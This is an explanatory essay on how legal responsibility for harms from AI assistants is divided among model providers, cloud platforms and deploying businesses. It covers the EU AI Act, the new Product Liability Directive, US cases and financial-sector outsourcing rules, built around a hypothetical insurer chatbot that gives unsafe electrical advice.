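Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow the part each company played. A firm whose service made no difference to the outcome would not be responsible for it, and no firm would be responsible for the whole chain. In the kitchen case, this probably clears the cloud platform. But it leaves the provider, which trained the model, and the insurer, which decided which questions the model would answer. Each controlled something that could have prevented the injury.

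Responsibility could instead go to whoever knew of the danger or could have dealt with it most cheaply. Suppose it would cost the insurer $5,000 to stop its assistant from giving electrical advice, and the provider $500,000 to train the model to give that advice safely. If only this insurer has customers with flooded kitchens, the insurer should act. If 1,000 companies would each have to spend the $5,000, the provider's fix costs a tenth of their combined total. Who should act therefore depends on how many other customers have the same problem, which the provider can find out more easily than the insurer.

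Some lawyers would skip the inquiry and make a business pay for the harm its activity causes, even if it was careful. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell of a paper by Cobbe and colleagues, the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for such strict liability, and for enterprise liability, which places the loss on the business as a whole. This is fairly simple when one company profits. Here the provider earns fees, the platform earns a margin and the insurer saves on staff, so the rule still requires choosing one of them or dividing the bill.

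The policyholder would probably prefer to claim against the insurer, because it is the only company whose name she knows. A rule that always let her do so would spare her from working out the supply chain. But the rule would be fair to the insurer only if the insurer could then recover from a supplier at fault, and standard contract terms make that difficult.

There is little evidence on which rule works best. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between the companies in these chains. The laws now in force mix all four ideas.

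### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what companies do before anyone gets hurt. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. The maker of a foundation model is the provider of that model, but a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, of the system. The insurer built its own assistant, so it is a system provider as well as a deployer.

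Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, a model provider must give documentation to companies that build on its model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) compares this with what the provider must prepare for regulators. The companies get high-level information about the model, how the provider developed it and where the data came from. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can get the fuller file, which details the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. An insurer deciding whether its assistant is safe to use would want some of the information in the fuller file.

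The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers providers a voluntary way to comply with the Act, including a standard documentation form. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Code does little to narrow this gap because it largely repeats the Act's own lists. Even the authorities have to ask for their part of the form. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they must give a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for their task, such as checking high-risk systems that another company has built on the model.

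The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, which it lists by use. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (Okoro and Radeljić, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 2026), but not home insurance claims. If the insurer began using the same model to price health cover, it would need a risk management system, detailed technical documentation, event logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy.

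A company that buys a finished system can take on these duties by accident. Article 25 makes it the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the company has only put its name on the system, a contract can allocate the duties differently, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. If the company changes the purpose, the original provider must cooperate and hand over information, unless it clearly said that its system must not be made high-risk.

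The Act does not settle who must comply after a buyer modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the buyer can become the provider of a new model if the modification takes a third as much computing as the original training. Almost no insurer will come near that. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of claims records takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about one ten-thousandth of the threshold if the original training took 10²⁵. The fine-tuned model could still refuse less than the original, so the threshold is a poor guide to who caused a harm.

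### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a part of it, such as a model, a tool or a service. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model. A buyer of a high-risk system can therefore tell its supplier that the law requires some of the terms it is asking for.

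The Act lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so. They worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system built on someone else's model, and turned the Act's main requirements into 94 checks and 488 questions. One question is whether the builder can see the whole computation, including what third-party components do. For a closed model, they suggest the provider's own model card as evidence.

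The Act is also unclear about how far up the chain the agreements must go. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two arrangements. In one, the system provider signs with every supplier, however remote. In the other, it signs only with its direct suppliers, and each of them gets what it needs from its own suppliers. If a recruitment agent has five direct suppliers and each relies on three others, the system provider signs 20 agreements under the first arrangement and five under the second. It may not know who the other 15 suppliers are. When an agent looks something up on the web, it also uses a service whose owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

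Schnurr recommends the chain of agreements, and it is hard to see how the alternative could work. But he also recommends that Article 25 bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. An insurer that uses Claude on Bedrock buys it from Anthropic, so it has a contract with the developer to build on. If the insurer uses Qwen there instead, the seller is AWS. Alibaba would owe the insurer nothing under this reading, and the insurer would depend on whatever AWS had obtained from Alibaba. Microsoft, which sells models through its cloud, was among the companies that gave the project support or input, though the paper presents only its author's views.

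His limit on opting out is sensible. A supplier that markets its product for high-risk work, or knowingly accepts such work, could not escape responsibility through a sentence in its terms. He also suggests letting a supplier show sensitive material, such as known vulnerabilities, to a trusted third party that would vouch for it to the buyer, which the parties can already write into a contract.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are not urgent for most buyers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems inside regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028. Some guides, including Okoro and Radeljić's, still give the old date. These dates do not affect the documentation that model providers owe under Article 53, or the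 duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which has applied to new systems since August 2026.

The policyholder could not get compensation under the Act either. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it, but anyone seeking compensation has to claim under another law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The law that applies may be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that people reach over a network. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

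A company that develops a product for its own use counts as the product's manufacturer, so the insurer would be the manufacturer of its assistant. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the model's provider. If both are liable, the policyholder can collect the whole $400,000 from either. The provider has a defence if the fault lay in the insurer's design or instructions, so the two companies would argue about whether the system prompt was at fault.

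Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from a missing safety update, while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under its provider's control, so a provider that loosened a filter in March could not rely on a January test that found no defect.

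Member states must refuse to enforce any contract term that excludes or limits what an injured person can claim under the directive. A notice in the chat window telling her to check important answers might affect what she could reasonably expect from the assistant, but it could not cap or waive her claim. The provider's "as is" clause does not bind her, since she never agreed to it.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property they don't use solely for business. It does not help the policyholders who hired builders after the assistant misread their cover in the storm, because their loss was financial. It does not help the insurer with its $30 million either. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over the careless use of AI.

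Even the injured policyholder faces a difficulty, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. The provider would compare its model to the newspaper. She would reply that the assistant, unlike a column printed for everyone, is software whose whole function was to answer her. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not settled the question. She would have a much easier case if the assistant itself had switched the power on through a smart meter.

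The law also depends on the country, because each member state has until 9 December to pass its own statute putting the directive into effect. A person cannot normally sue a private company under an EU directive alone. If her country is late, she would have to use the law based on the 1985 directive, and lawyers still dispute whether software is a product under that law. An insurer that sells in several countries should check the statute in each. It should also check when its model was released, because a model released before the deadline stays under the old rules until the provider substantially modifies it.

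### American statutes and cases

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. Colorado passed the best-known state statute in 2024, and its original text divides duties between developers and deployers much as the EU does. Developers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and insurance, would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give deployers documentation on known risks and limits, and report any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. Deployers would have to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Only the state attorney general could sue. The text largely leaves insurers to Colorado's existing insurance rules.

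Colorado has kept revisiting the law. In 2025, before any of it had applied, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. That December, the president criticised it by name in an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A buyer should check what has amended or replaced the 2024 text before building a compliance programme on it.

Courts have meanwhile applied older laws, and several have refused to let deployers or vendors escape liability by blaming each other. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Canadian decisions don't bind American judges, but a company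 that puts a chatbot on its website should expect a similar ruling elsewhere.

Courts have also let claims against vendors go ahead. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and sued Workday when they turned him down. Workday argued that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the discrimination case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of the hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, made a similar argument in Massachusetts and also failed to get the case against it dismissed. It settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing.

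These are early rulings, and they concern vendors whose products scored or rejected particular people. They apply less directly to the supplier of a general model that a customer has turned into a screening tool. In the closest case on that point, a mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims continue against both companies, including the claim that Google had supplied a component. The judge limited the claims to defects in the app and excluded the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction similar to the European one between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether Google was liable.

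### Rules that keep responsibility with the buyer

Financial regulators hold the buyer responsible, because they supervise it and often have no power over its supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own legal duties. The act also lists what the contract must contain. For a service that supports a critical or important function, this includes precise service levels, rights of access and audit, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends.

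British rules also leave responsibility with the regulated firm. In 2018 the bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new system, built by an IT company in its parent's group that itself relied on dozens of subcontractors. Many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, partly for failing to manage that outsourcing. They later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. A bank that accepted a provider's system card without enough checking would be in a similar position.

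American insurers are in a similar position under a model bulletin that state insurance commissioners agreed on in 2023 and roughly half the states have adopted. Insurers are expected to answer for decisions they make with AI, including third-party AI, and to seek audit rights and cooperation with regulators from their suppliers.

These rules matter more as firms buy more of their AI. Okoro and Radeljić cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of responding firms used AI, and about a third of the uses were third-party implementations. The rules also help banks negotiate, because a bank can truthfully say that it cannot sign without audit rights, while an ordinary company can only request them. Large cloud platforms already offer special terms to financial customers for this reason.

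Regulators have also begun to supervise some suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers, which includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. When one of these platforms runs a model, that supervision might cover the servers and the platform's own filters, but it would not cover the model's training.

### The kitchen injury, by contract and by law

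Suppose the insurer sells home insurance in an EU country that has put the directive into effect, and runs its assistant through Bedrock on a Claude model released after the deadline. The contracts put nearly all the cost of the injury on the insurer, but the law gives the policyholder more choice about whom to hold responsible.

| Company | Under the contracts | Towards the policyholder under the directive |
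|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Bears the $400,000 and probably recovers little | Liable as manufacturer of the assistant, whatever its chat notice says |
| Model provider | Made no promise about advice, and may have a claim against the insurer | Liable if the model was a defective component, unless the insurer's design was to blame |
| Cloud platform | Owes no credit, because the request succeeded | Liable only if its own service was defective, for example if it dropped a filter |

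If she sues the insurer and wins, the insurer pays her and then tries to recover the money from Anthropic. Their contract disclaims any warranty of accuracy and makes the insurer responsible for judging outputs. The $400,000 claim is under the contract's $2 million cap, but the insurer would have trouble recovering it because Anthropic broke no promise.

If she sues the provider instead, she can collect the full $400,000 from it. The provider can then use its indemnity to recover the money from the insurer, because the directive protects her but leaves companies largely free to divide the loss among themselves. OpenAI's terms include an indemnity for claims about outputs and customers' applications, which would make the insurer cover the whole loss and the legal fees, with no cap. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. It would apply if the insurer had broken the usage policy, for instance by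 leaving out a human review that the policy required. Otherwise the two companies would have to ask a court to divide the loss between them.

So the contract may decide who finally pays, but only if that party can pay. If the insurer had gone bankrupt, its indemnity would be worth little and the provider would have to bear the loss. A provider therefore has a reason to care whether its customers are solvent, insured and careful, and it might ask a small company with a medical chatbot for proof of insurance.

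Resale widens the gap between contract and law. Suppose the insurer had bought a finished assistant from a small vendor. The model provider's usage rules would pass through the vendor to the insurer, but the provider's promises rarely do, so a vendor that accepted liability for the injury might recover nothing from the provider. The directive makes one allowance for small firms by letting a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance not to claim against that company. Under such an agreement, the policyholder could still sue the small company, but the larger manufacturer could not recover from it any compensation the manufacturer had paid.

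An insurer could negotiate a contract with its provider that is closer to the law. It could ask for a clause that makes each company bear the share of an injury claim that its own part caused, with the provider's share outside the cap. The provider is already liable to the injured person for its share, so the clause would only stop it from passing that share on to the insurer.

### Should buyers answer for what they cannot inspect?

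Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act because it could make a customer responsible for how another company had trained a model. They argued that the customer could not comply, the company that trained the model would face no duty, and some customers would claim compliance they could not prove. The final Act partly addresses this criticism through Article 53 and the written agreement, but Punzi and colleagues' account of what builders receive suggests that much of it still applies.

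Providers reply that only the deployer knows how the model will be used, and in the kitchen case they are right. The insurer knew that its customers have burst pipes. It could have tested the assistant with 50 questions about wet wiring without access to the model's weights, just as a car hire firm can notice that the brakes have failed without understanding metallurgy. A provider serving thousands of customers, many of whom forbid it to keep their prompts, could not have listed every such danger in advance.

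The reply is much weaker if the cause is different. Suppose the insurer had tested those 50 questions in January, and the assistant had told every customer to call an electrician. In March the provider adjusted the model's safety classifier and the warnings stopped. The insurer could have worked out what to test from knowing how the assistant would be used, but not when to test again. Cobbe and colleagues make the more general point that assessing risk requires knowing both how a system was made and how it is used, and often nobody knows both.

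A financial regulator might still blame the insurer for choosing a supplier that could change the service without telling it. That is fair to a large bank, which can refuse to sign, but harsher on a local insurance broker that gets the same terms as everyone else. If no supplier will sell the broker a service that includes notice of changes, the rule effectively means the broker shouldn't use these models for anything important, which may sometimes be right.

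It would be better if a buyer's duty to know about a model came with a right to be told about it. The buyer would be responsible for its prompts, tools and choice of use, and for testing what it has access to. The provider would be responsible for changes it did not disclose. The Product Liability Directive already goes some way towards this for physical injuries, since a provider that keeps control of its model remains responsible for later updates. The provider's defence is that the insurer's design caused the harm, which will be hard to argue if the provider changed the model in March and told nobody.
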